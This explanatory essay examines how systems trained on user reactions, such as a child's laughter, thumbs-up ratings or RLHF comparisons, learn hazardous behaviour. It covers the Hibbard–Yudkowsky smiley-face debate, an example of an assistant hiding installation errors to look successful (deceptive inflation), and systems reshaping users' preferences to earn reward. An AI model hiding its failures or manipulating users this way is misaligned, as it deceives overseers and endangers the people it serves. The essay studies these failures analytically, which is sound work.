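# Learning from the reactions of users who cannot recognise danger

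## Reward from reactions, and users who miss danger

Some machines learn from how people react to them. A robot can count laughs, a video service can count minutes watched, and a chatbot can collect thumbs-up marks. Each system then does more of whatever drew the better reaction, which is used in place of a judgement that the action was good. This works fairly well when people can tell good actions from harmful ones, but small children often can't, and adults sometimes can't either.

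Suppose a toy robot learns to repeat whatever makes a two-year-old laugh. It pushes a plastic cup off a low table and the child laughs, so it does this more often. Then it pushes off a drinking glass. The crash is louder, the child laughs harder, and by evening the robot breaks glasses in preference to singing, pulling faces or anything else it can do. The laughter is real, the microphone picks it up correctly, and the learning rule works as its designers intended. But the robot's reward depends only on the child's laughter, and the child is too young to recognise that broken glass is dangerous.

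### How a reaction becomes a reward

The toy is a case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The score is the reward. The rule by which the system picks an action in each situation is its policy, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, their survey of robots that learn this way, give the quantity to maximise as

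G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the Rs are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nothing else enters the sum. If a harm does not lower one of the Rs, now or later, training gives the system no reason to avoid it.

A reaction reward is a reward that comes from the user's response. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a joke-telling robot that had nothing else to go on. Software estimated from a camera how likely it was that the listener was smiling, and from a microphone how likely it was that the listener was laughing. It then averaged each estimate from the punchline to the end of the joke:

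R = ½ × (average smile) + ½ × (average laughter)

The robot tried each kind of action once. It then chose the best-scoring kind nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. The random choices let such a system discover new actions that work, and would lead the toy robot to push its first glass. In a study with 24 participants, Weber and colleagues found that learning from laughs and smiles alone significantly improved the robot's joke-telling compared with a version that did not learn.

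R cannot fall below 0. Bored and frightened listeners both produce scores near 0, so this kind of reward cannot mark an action as worse than dull.

Other designs do register displeasure, though not always with much force. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, put a robot tutor into three preschool classrooms for two months in a study with 34 children aged three to five. Software read each child's face for valence, meaning how pleasant the child's feeling looked (from −100 to 100), and for engagement (from 0 to 100). The reward was

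r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

Between the first and last sessions, valence rose among children whose robot learned from them and fell among the others, so the method seems to have cheered children up. But the reward formula gives the robot 60 points when a child has the worst possible valence and full engagement, and only 58 when a child is mildly happy (valence 40) and half engaged. Nothing suggests that this did any harm in the classrooms, where the robot's actions were things like laughing, yawning and making remarks about suitcases. A robot with the same formula and dangerous options would sometimes earn more reward by alarming a child than by mildly pleasing one.

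Systems also learn from signals other than laughter and facial expression. Akalin and Loutfi describe robots that learned from button presses, from strokes and taps on the body of a robot dog, and from spoken ratings ranging from "very funny" to "not funny". One chess companion for children used the change in the child's estimated mood as its reward. The signals available to online services include watch time, return visits, thumbs-up marks and heart emojis.

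Chatbots mostly learn from users' and raters' reactions indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, and the chatbot then trains on the predictions. The reward model lets developers score millions of answers that no person has read. But if raters liked an answer because they missed an error in it, the reward model will tend to score answers with similar errors highly.

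Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the textbook cases, the system interferes with the measuring device, as when a cleaning robot covers its own camera and so detects no dirt. The toy robot earns its reward by making the child laugh, without any such interference, but it still defeats the purpose because its makers wanted the child to be unhurt as well as happy.

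### Three ways to miss a danger

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and the risk is the chance and severity of that harm taken together. Users fail to penalise hazards for different reasons, which affect what a system learns in different ways.

Sometimes the user does not see the hazard. The toy robot dances, and its wheels fray a lamp cable behind the sofa. The child laughs as much as at a dance that damages nothing. Both dances earn the same reward, so training does not favour either one, and whether the cable is damaged depends on chance.

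A user can also see a hazard without understanding it. For example, a robot takes a bright bottle of drain cleaner from the cupboard under the sink. A child sees the bottle clearly, but responds to its colour and to the surprise. Adults are often in this position too. Someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines can read all of a wrong answer and give it a thumbs-up without realising it is wrong.

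The third possibility is that the user enjoys the hazard. For example, the robot might tow the child across the landing on a blanket, faster and faster, towards the stairs. The dangerous version gets more reward than the safe one because the child enjoys the speed that makes it dangerous. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the danger, whereas if the child hadn't noticed the hazard, training would favour neither version.

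The remedy depends on the kind of case. A user who knows about cables will penalise the frayed one once they are shown it. With the drain cleaner, the user has to learn what the bottle contains, or someone else has to do the judging. With the blanket ride, knowledge may not be enough, since an older child can know that stairs are dangerous and want the ride anyway. Real cases mix the three. The two-year-old in the glass example sees the glass break, does not understand that shards are dangerous, and loves the noise.

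### Errors that average out and errors that do not

All feedback from people contains mistakes, and engineers can handle many of them well. Weber and colleagues averaged the smile and laughter readings, partly to keep outliers from distorting what the robot learned. Gordon and colleagues smoothed their face readings over 20 frames. Averaging and smoothing work on errors that are as likely to be too high as too low.

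Suppose the score an action receives on one occasion is

score = v + b + noise

where v is the score a well-informed adult would give, b is a steady error attached to that action, and the noise varies from one occasion to the next and averages zero. Over n occasions the typical size of the averaged noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If it starts at 0.3, then after nine trials it is 0.1, and after 900 it is 0.01. The steady error b stays where it was. Say singing has v = 0.6 and b = 0, while glass-breaking has v = 0.1 and b = 0.8. The averages settle at 0.6 and 0.9. Early on, noise may hide the difference, and the robot may sing a good deal. With more data it grows more certain of the wrong ranking. More users do not help either, if they are all two.

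Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots tend to give more reward than punishment. This bias is not always a problem. If it raises the score of every action by the same amount, b, the ranking of actions does not change. It becomes a problem when b is larger for hazardous actions than for safe ones, as happens when a user enjoys a hazard.

### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

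The idea of basing a machine's values on human expressions of happiness is older than any of these robots. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed it in a 2001 magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning needs some set of values to reinforce behaviour, so he proposed choosing those values well. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire that ability into more capable machines, with human happiness reinforcing their behaviour.

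Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so in the column he warns against reducing the values to one number and offers a mother's love for her children as the model. He also suggests adding predicted future happiness and measures such as health. These additions matter a good deal for a toddler, because a mother regularly does things that make a two-year-old cry.

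In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list that expert-trained recognition of happy faces and voices would be satisfied by an imagined euphoria drug, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the system would appear to work until it had the physical power to make them. Hibbard replied on 30 May that this describes a reflex and not a mind, and that an intelligent machine would model the long-term causes of happiness, such as family, food, freedom and friends. He pointed out that babies start with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, and develop a rich attachment from them.

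A draft of Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), quoted in Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), replaced the mannequins with smiling faces. In it, a network learns to recognise smiling people. Yudkowsky then asks, if a superintelligence had such code at its core, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard found the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person. In a message of 5 June 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard added that when people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a system that recognises expressions better than humans do.

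Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smiley-faces, but argued in *Magical Categories* that noticing a difference between two things is separate from sorting them the way a person wants. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Any feasible set of labelled examples is consistent with a vast number of those divisions. If the examples contain no molecular smiley-faces, a rule that counts them as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that does not. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which may not be true, about an army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from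 sunny ones.

Hibbard answered this too. People agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and in a message of 15 June 2006 Hibbard argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about how to sort things will learn to sort them as people do. By then Hibbard had replaced fixed recognition with a two-part design from 2004. One process keeps learning to recognise happiness and is rewarded when people agree with it. A second process learns how to act and is rewarded for the happiness that the first recognises. Hibbard kept human happiness as the basic value, as a message of 7 June makes plain. Yudkowsky objected to the newer design because agreement is another reaction that a powerful enough machine could manufacture.

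Hibbard's position on recognition looks reasonable, at least for cases that people would find obvious. But *Magical Categories* contains a second argument that does not depend on recognition. Even a machine with a flawless concept of a smile would, in Yudkowsky's words, "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". Hibbard later conceded something close to this, writing in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the machine would earn its reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. The note credits Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, not Yudkowsky, with the general point and calls the smiley-face argument moot, which seems a little ungenerous given the euphoria drug of 2003.

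Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes that the machine score possible futures by the values people hold now, rather than the values they would hold in those futures, so that it gains nothing by altering people. The book also averages scores over everyone, partly to filter out individual inconsistency. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct errors that people share.

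The repair does little for the two-year-old. Both men were arguing about machines powerful enough to remake human beings, but the toy robot has no need to remake the child, whose present values already favour the broken glass. Hibbard evidently saw that children were a special case, because the book says that minors are "not competent to assign values to histories" and has parents or guardians assign them instead.

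### Kinds of evidence

Hibbard and Yudkowsky offered arguments but no data in their exchange. The most direct test would be to let a robot try dangerous actions on toddlers and learn from their laughter, but no ethics committee would allow it. Researchers therefore study the question indirectly, in several ways.

Mathematical models can show what a system will learn if its users' errors take a certain form, but not whether real users make those errors. Studies of infants and children can provide that evidence by testing what makes a baby laugh and which hazards a child of a given age can recognise. These studies seldom involve a machine that learns from the child, and the experimenters use pretend hazards or keep the hazards out of reach.

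Training experiments with simulated users can reproduce the whole training loop, including harmful outcomes, without hurting anyone. Their main weakness is that the experimenter chooses how gullible the simulated user is. Scalable oversight refers to methods for having a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. Experiments on it measure how often the judge is wrong, usually on questions with known answers and with adults or smaller models as judges. They are much more relevant to users who do not understand a hazard than to users who enjoy one.

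Some users of deployed products have been injured, but companies rarely publish the exact reward their systems train on. This can make it hard to tell whether a harmful action came from users' reactions or from something else in the design.

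## What a system learns from feedback that leaves out harm

The glass-breaking example used an assumed gap of 0.8 between the score a well-informed adult would have given the action (0.1) and the score inferred from the child's laughter (0.9). Several researchers have built mathematical models of how such gaps arise and how they affect training. They mostly had adults and chatbots in mind, so their results need some additions before they apply to a two-year-old.

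### Feedback on what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied RLHF in which the person giving feedback sees only part of what the system does. Their model starts from complete sequences of events, from the beginning of a task to its end. Each sequence s has a true return G(s), the total reward it deserves by the person's own values. The person looks at two sequences and picks the better one, with some noise:

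P(picks s over s′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

The number β sets how consistent the person is. With β = 1 and a difference of 2 points, the person picks the better sequence about 88% of the time. Anyone who knows the 88% can use the formula to recover the 2 points. With enough comparisons, a person who sees everything therefore reveals all the returns, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

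Then Lang and colleagues take away part of the person's view. The person sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file or a camera image, and forms a belief B about what lies behind it. B(s′ | o) is the probability the person gives to sequence s′ after seeing o. The person judges by the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the person considers possible. Ordinary RLHF treats the choices as those of someone who saw everything, so it learns G_obs in place of G. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs. They write J for a policy's average true return.

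In one of their examples, an assistant installs CUDA, a software package for graphics cards, while the user reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages by adding a few characters to its command. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and a success earns 6 points. A failure with a visible error message loses 5 points, and a failure with the message hidden loses 6, because the user then has more trouble repairing it. Skipping the installation scores 0.

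A hidden failure and a skipped installation leave the same gap in the log. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that a gap means a hidden failure, the user's expected value for a gap is 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True average, J | Apparent average, J_obs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts the installation openly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts it and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
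| Skips it | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this user's feedback produces an assistant that hides errors. A more suspicious user would prevent this, because with these numbers open attempts score best once the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above about 83%. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version of the example. When they then ran the training with a simulated user, the assistant's behaviour switched at the threshold they had predicted.

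### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The hidden failure appears to be worth −0.6 but is really worth −6, so its overestimation error is 5.4. It happens in half of the attempts, so the error-hiding policy's average overestimation error is 2.7.

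Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy, for which they use the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher J_obs. This definition does not require intent. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower J, which means it gives up real value to make its good work visible.

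In their example of overjustification, another installation prints nothing when it succeeds. A suspicious user takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print long logs that the user would rather not see. They also compare the assistant to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

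Their main theorem is that a policy which is best by appearance but not in truth must show at least one of the two, compared with a policy which is best in truth but not by appearance. The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

Replacing the truly best policy with the apparently best one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, which can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since J_obs has also risen. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, since J has fallen.

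The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. It also assumes a single evaluator whose values do not change and who chooses by the noisy rule above. Lang and colleagues admit that real people do not choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. Finally, the theorem assumes that the evaluator does not know the policy. An evaluator who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, and J_obs would equal J.

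The theorem does not show how much true return the policy loses, and the loss could be very small. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards that rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. That error alone does not show that the trained policy is harmful, let alone catastrophic.

### If the designers knew what the evaluator believes

Part of the trouble is that RLHF treats the evaluator as someone who saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that even if the designers knew B exactly and corrected for it, the feedback would determine G only up to a constant and a remainder that they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B is the set of changes to the returns that leave every average the evaluator computes unchanged, and im Γ is the set of returns that some reward function could produce.

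The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the user thinks the two equally likely, a value of 6 for each produces the same feedback as −94 for an open success and 106 for one with errors suppressed. No amount of feedback can distinguish these two sets of values, and a system that settled on the second would have a very strong reason to suppress errors. In the silent installation example, the ambiguity is zero and the correction recovers the true returns.

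Lang and colleagues tried the correction with a simulated user in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of those successes to luck, and it failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity. They also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about B lead to only small mistakes about G. In practice, though, nobody knows B for a real person, and people do not hold probabilities over complete sequences of events.

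### A child who sees everything

The evaluator in this model would judge correctly if they could see everything, but a two-year-old can watch the glass fall and break and still laugh. Lang and colleagues do not discuss such a user, so applying their model to children extends it.

The extension is easiest if the sequence of events continues after the laugh. Ten minutes later, someone may walk across the floor in bare feet. The child has seen everything so far but gives no probability to any sequence in which a foot gets cut. B therefore puts all its weight on harmless endings, and G_obs is the value of a harmless crash. With the earlier numbers, G is 0.1 and G_obs is 0.9, so the overestimation error is 0.8, as assumed in the example. *RLHS* (2025) treats mispredicting later consequences as a different problem from partial observability, because the analysis by Lang and colleagues ends with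 the interaction. The two problems do differ in practice, since a better camera would help only with partial observability, but the algebra is the same once the sequence includes later events.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to the child's case. They point out that a person can have access to everything and lack the capacity to judge it, like a reader who cannot tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. In their model the evaluator notices features, such as "simple" or "contains an error", and adds up the believed strength of each feature times its weight:

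score = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (weight of feature)

In one example, an evaluator reads four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator therefore believes the strength of "vulnerability" is 0 in all four blocks. The weight it gives vulnerabilities is multiplied by 0 each time, so it never affects a score. A weight of −1,000 fits the feedback as well as a weight of +1, and a system that happened to infer +1 would reward vulnerable code.

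Lang and Forré show that adding one more block fixes this if the block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice. That block's score shows the weight. Designers who know which vulnerabilities the evaluator notices can apply the weight to the block the evaluator misread.

This repair would only partly work for a toddler. If the child never recognises danger, extra scenes cannot show how much weight danger should have. The child does notice a cut after it happens, and cries, but crying measures how much the cut hurts at that moment, which may be a poor guide to how serious the injury is.

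In an example from Lang and Forré, a child called Alice scores four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. From these scores and the known features of the stories, they work out that Alice likes jumbled storytelling (weight 2) and scariness (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). These are the right weights for writing stories that Alice enjoys, but a child who enjoys a hazard is a different case.

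The same method applied to the blanket ride would correctly find that a child likes going fast towards the stairs. There is no false belief to correct. In both papers' models, the evaluator's own values define what is good, but those are the wrong values to use here, so someone else has to provide the score for safety.

### When a reward omits something people value

Overestimation describes how a single action gets the wrong score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot that keeps changing the world to raise a score that covers only some of what a person cares about. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each. Because resources are limited, the robot cannot keep raising all of them forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

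Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would earn more reward, so the optimisation would not have finished. This happens even if the reward does not penalise the missing attributes.

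They illustrate the model with a content recommendation service that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and quality, and no attribute can fall below 0. Revenue and quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total at first rises and can reach 20, with each attribute at 5, so anyone who checked early on would find that the service was making things better. The total then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and quality at about 7.07 each and the other two at 0. The rewarded part grows throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

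Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not be a bad one, even when a missing attribute reaches its floor. Their second theorem gives two conditions for disaster. The first is that, for any chosen level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. Under these conditions, fully optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute leads to a state below the chosen level of utility.

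A child's safety can certainly fall very low, but the theorems apply only to attributes that compete with the reward for resources. Safety competes with speed on the blanket ride, but the robot gains nothing by fraying the lamp cable. The theorems also describe optimisation that runs to completion, and a toy robot with a few dozen moves will stop far short of that.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both omitted and misjudged requirements as errors in a reward. It notes that reducing a complex goal to one number does not prove that reward hacking will follow, since for some tasks one number ranks everything correctly. The damage occurs when selection for high scores makes a rare error common.

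The joke-telling robot's rule, under which one choice in ten is random, shows how large this effect can be. A robot that follows the same rule with ten kinds of action to choose from breaks glasses on about 1% of its turns while another action has the best average, and on about 91% once glass-breaking does.

A hazard can disrupt training even when it does not get the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The familiar harmful kind scores a bad output above the best one. A second kind scores a bad output above the system's current average but below the best output. Training can then stall near the bad output for some time before moving on, which would matter if that output were a dangerous game.

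Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can hold every missing attribute constant, gains in reward are real gains, but this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions, but it also requires the person to recognise when safety has become most important, which a two-year-old cannot do.

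*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. In the recommendation example, stopping at a total of 20 would have been ideal, but someone would have had to measure diversity and well-being to know when to stop.

### A game on the edge of a sofa

In the examples so far, harm was either certain or had no stated probability. Many dangers to children are rare, which makes the problem worse.

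Suppose a robot knows two bouncing games. On the floor, each round earns 5 points of laughter and nothing goes wrong. On the edge of a sofa, each round earns 8 points, but one round in a hundred ends in a fall. A well-informed adult would score a round with a fall at −600. The true average for the edge game is then

0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−600) = 7.92 − 6 = 1.92

so the floor game is better by more than 3 points a round. The robot's ranking depends on what its reward records when the child falls.

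| How the reward scores a fall | Floor game | Edge game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No laughter, so 0 | 5 | 7.92 |
| Crying, at −20 | 5 | 7.72 |
| As the adult would, at −600 | 5 | 1.92 |

The smile-and-laughter reward of the joke-telling robot could not fall below 0, so a robot with that kind of reward would be in the first row. Counting crying as −20 sounds like a serious penalty, since it cancels two and a half good rounds. Yet it lowers the average by only 0.2 compared with the first row, because falls are rare. For the floor game to win, a fall would have to cost c points, where

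7.92 − 0.01c < 5

which means that c must be greater than 292. Crying would have to count more than 36 times as heavily as the laughter of a good round.

The right penalty depends on why the child is crying, which the microphone does not detect. Setting the penalty at 300 would fix this example, but children also cry because they are tired or because a game has ended. A robot that lost 300 points for each bout of crying would learn never to end a game.

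### Why more of the same data does not help

The chance of 100 rounds on the edge without a fall is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So in more than a third of homes, the robot's record after 100 rounds contains a hundred scores of 8 and no sign of danger.

Averaging over more rounds would not correct the mild score for a fall, because the error is the same each time. If crying scores −20, the average for the riskier game settles at 7.72, which is 2.72 points above the floor game. For the floor game to rank higher after 100 rounds, the child would have to fall at least 11 times, when the expected number is 1.

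Data from other homes would contain the same error, with every fall recorded as −20. Lang and colleagues show in theory that deceptive inflation still occurs even with unlimited comparisons. Their assistant that hides errors has learned exactly what the user's feedback implies.

If an adult scored each fall at −600, the average scores would eventually rank the two games correctly. But the adult's scores would vary far more from round to round, with a standard deviation of about 60, compared with about 2.8 when a fall counts as −20. The robot would need roughly 1,500 rounds before the gap between the two games was twice the uncertainty, and the child would have fallen about 15 times by then. Even with perfectly accurate feedback, the robot would learn about rare accidents slowly, and the child would get hurt in the meantime, which is a reason to give the robot some knowledge of falls before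 it starts.

### Changing the user to make reward easier to earn

The child in the sofa example has fixed tastes, but real users' tastes change, partly because of what a system does. The system can therefore also raise its reward by changing those tastes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a service that predicts which articles people will click. Its score can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become more predictable, for instance when the articles it shows drive away everyone whose clicks are hard to guess. The designers want only the first, but their measure of accuracy does not distinguish the two.

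A system can have this sort of incentive without acting on it. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner chooses between two moves. One of them, called "cooperate", lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. The learner's goal covers only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Simple learners passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed, even though each copy still trained only on its immediate reward. One likely reason is that copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra reward when the method compared scores.

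Another standard learner failed without any such addition. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, cooperating tended to coincide with good rewards from earlier cooperation, and the learner partly attributed those rewards to the current move.

In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that users could be influenced, so the result shows only that the training method can increase such influence. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

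*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model in which a person's reward function can change and the system's actions can change it. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores them at −100 the first time he is shown them, but seeing them changes him, and he scores them at +100 from then on. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets the highest total by changing him in this way.

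A nervous child could be in Bob's position. Suppose the child dislikes the sofa edge and gives it −2 in each of the first three rounds, then gets used to it and gives it 8 in every later round. Leaving falls aside, H rounds on the edge earn −6 + 8(H − 3), and H rounds on the floor earn 5H. The edge earns more when H is above 10, so a robot that plans more than 10 rounds ahead has a reason to train the child out of a useful fear.

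Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, the change from one to the other is permanent, and actions have predictable outcomes. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises the sum of reactions as they occur has an incentive to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Language models trained on simulated users have since learned to influence them in harmful ways.

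### Would a shorter horizon remove the incentive?

An obvious response is to make systems plan less far ahead. In the example of the nervous child, a robot that plans fewer than 10 rounds ahead stays on the floor. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon can help in two ways. Some kinds of influence take too many steps for the system to learn, and others are possible but do not increase its total reward within the horizon.

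A short horizon can also hide delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models towards users' well-being, makes a related criticism of chatbots. People usually rate answers within a single session, and they favour what feels supportive at the time over what serves them later.

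As with clickbait, a longer horizon can change what the robot chooses in the sofa game. If crying scores −20, an average run of 100 rounds on the edge includes one fall and earns 99 × 8 − 20 = 772 points. If a fall also stops play for the length of 55 rounds, the average drops to 772/155, or just under 5. A robot that counts the lost playtime will then choose the floor, but one that scores each round separately will never count it. A long horizon would therefore protect a child who falls and cannot play for a while, but it would also give the robot a reason to wear down the nervous child's fear.

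Shortening the horizon is also harder than it sounds, as the tests by Krueger and colleagues showed. When a single round already scores 7.72 on the edge and 5 on the floor, the robot prefers the edge even at the shortest horizon. The objection is fair against the theory of influence, but it does not address the more basic problem of a reward that leaves out harm.

Users can sometimes resist a recommendation algorithm's influence by planning ahead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person whose engagement does not always match their real interests, and who tries to steer the algorithm by choosing what to engage with. Users can steer it if they plan beyond a critical horizon, which depends on the type of user. Otherwise the algorithm steers them towards its own objective. Toddlers do not plan what to laugh at, so they presumably fall short of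 that horizon.

Another approach is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start, which resembles Hibbard's later proposal to score futures by the values people hold now. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock a person into those early preferences. A therapy chatbot built this way could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question. They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system would do nothing in many settings. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person, including both the fearful and the fearless child, would prefer it to no action.

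*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing a system some influence over a person's preferences, but limiting how far it may shift them in total and in any one step. The limits need a baseline, which in the proposal depends partly on the person's stage of development. That baseline is hard to set for a two-year-old, because children's tastes change quickly even without a robot, and parents change them on purpose.

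## What infants' smiles and laughter respond to

A two-year-old may laugh because a crash is loud or a ride is fast. Babies start smiling and laughing much earlier, and some of their smiles seem to depend on whether they control what is happening. A baby who finds that kicking makes a toy move will often smile at the toy. A machine that learns from smiles might therefore get them just by responding to the baby, even if its responses are unsafe.

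### A ribbon from a foot to a mobile

Carolyn Rovee-Collier, an American psychologist, made the original observation at home. Her six-week-old son was crying, so she used the silk belt of her dress to tie his foot to the mobile above him. He kicked more while his foot was tied to the mobile and stopped when it was not. Sen and Gredebäck (2021), in *Making the World Behave*, count more than 100 later papers that used her method.

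The standard experiment, which Rovee and Rovee first published in 1969, lasts 15 minutes. A baby lies in a crib with a ribbon running from one ankle to one of two stands, only one of which holds a mobile. For the first three minutes, called the baseline, the ribbon goes to the empty stand, and the experimenter counts how often the baby kicks. For the next nine minutes, called acquisition, the ribbon goes to the stand with the mobile, so each kick shakes the mobile and a harder kick shakes it more. For the last three minutes, called extinction, the ribbon goes back to the empty stand. Psychologists call a dependable link between what a baby does and what happens next a contingency.

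Two-month-olds at least doubled their kicking in the first couple of minutes of acquisition, and three-month-olds tripled it. One journal reviewer called the behaviour "something a cockroach could learn", and another refused to believe the data because the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had said that babies could not do this. Piaget had watched his own two-month-old son shake toys in much the same way, and took the movements for an expression of joy.

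If babies kicked only out of joy, they should kick with both legs. In later experiments, they increased their kicking only with the leg connected to the mobile, and when the experimenters moved the ribbon to the other ankle, the babies switched legs. After a few days of practice, three-month-olds still recognised the mobile a week later, and with occasional chances to work it again, they remembered it for five months.

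### How much babies learn, and what kind of learning it is

Most of these experiments took place in babies' homes, and they have worked less well in laboratories. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, reviewed the laboratory studies and found that in some, up to 74% of the babies dropped out because they cried, sucked their fingers, rolled over or became drowsy. By the usual criterion, a baby has learned if it ends up kicking at least 1.5 times as often as at baseline. In one experiment, 11 of 29 three-month-olds failed to meet this criterion. In another, 71% of four-month-olds met it, but the experiment had no comparison group whose display moved independently of the babies' movements, so some babies may have kicked more only because they became more excited as the session went on.

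The same team's earlier study, *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, did have a comparison group. The researchers tested 104 babies aged four, six and eight months, some of whom could animate a cartoon face on a screen by moving one arm. The babies who could control the face were no more active overall than babies who saw as much animation at moments unrelated to their movements. But they became active faster and favoured the arm that controlled the face.

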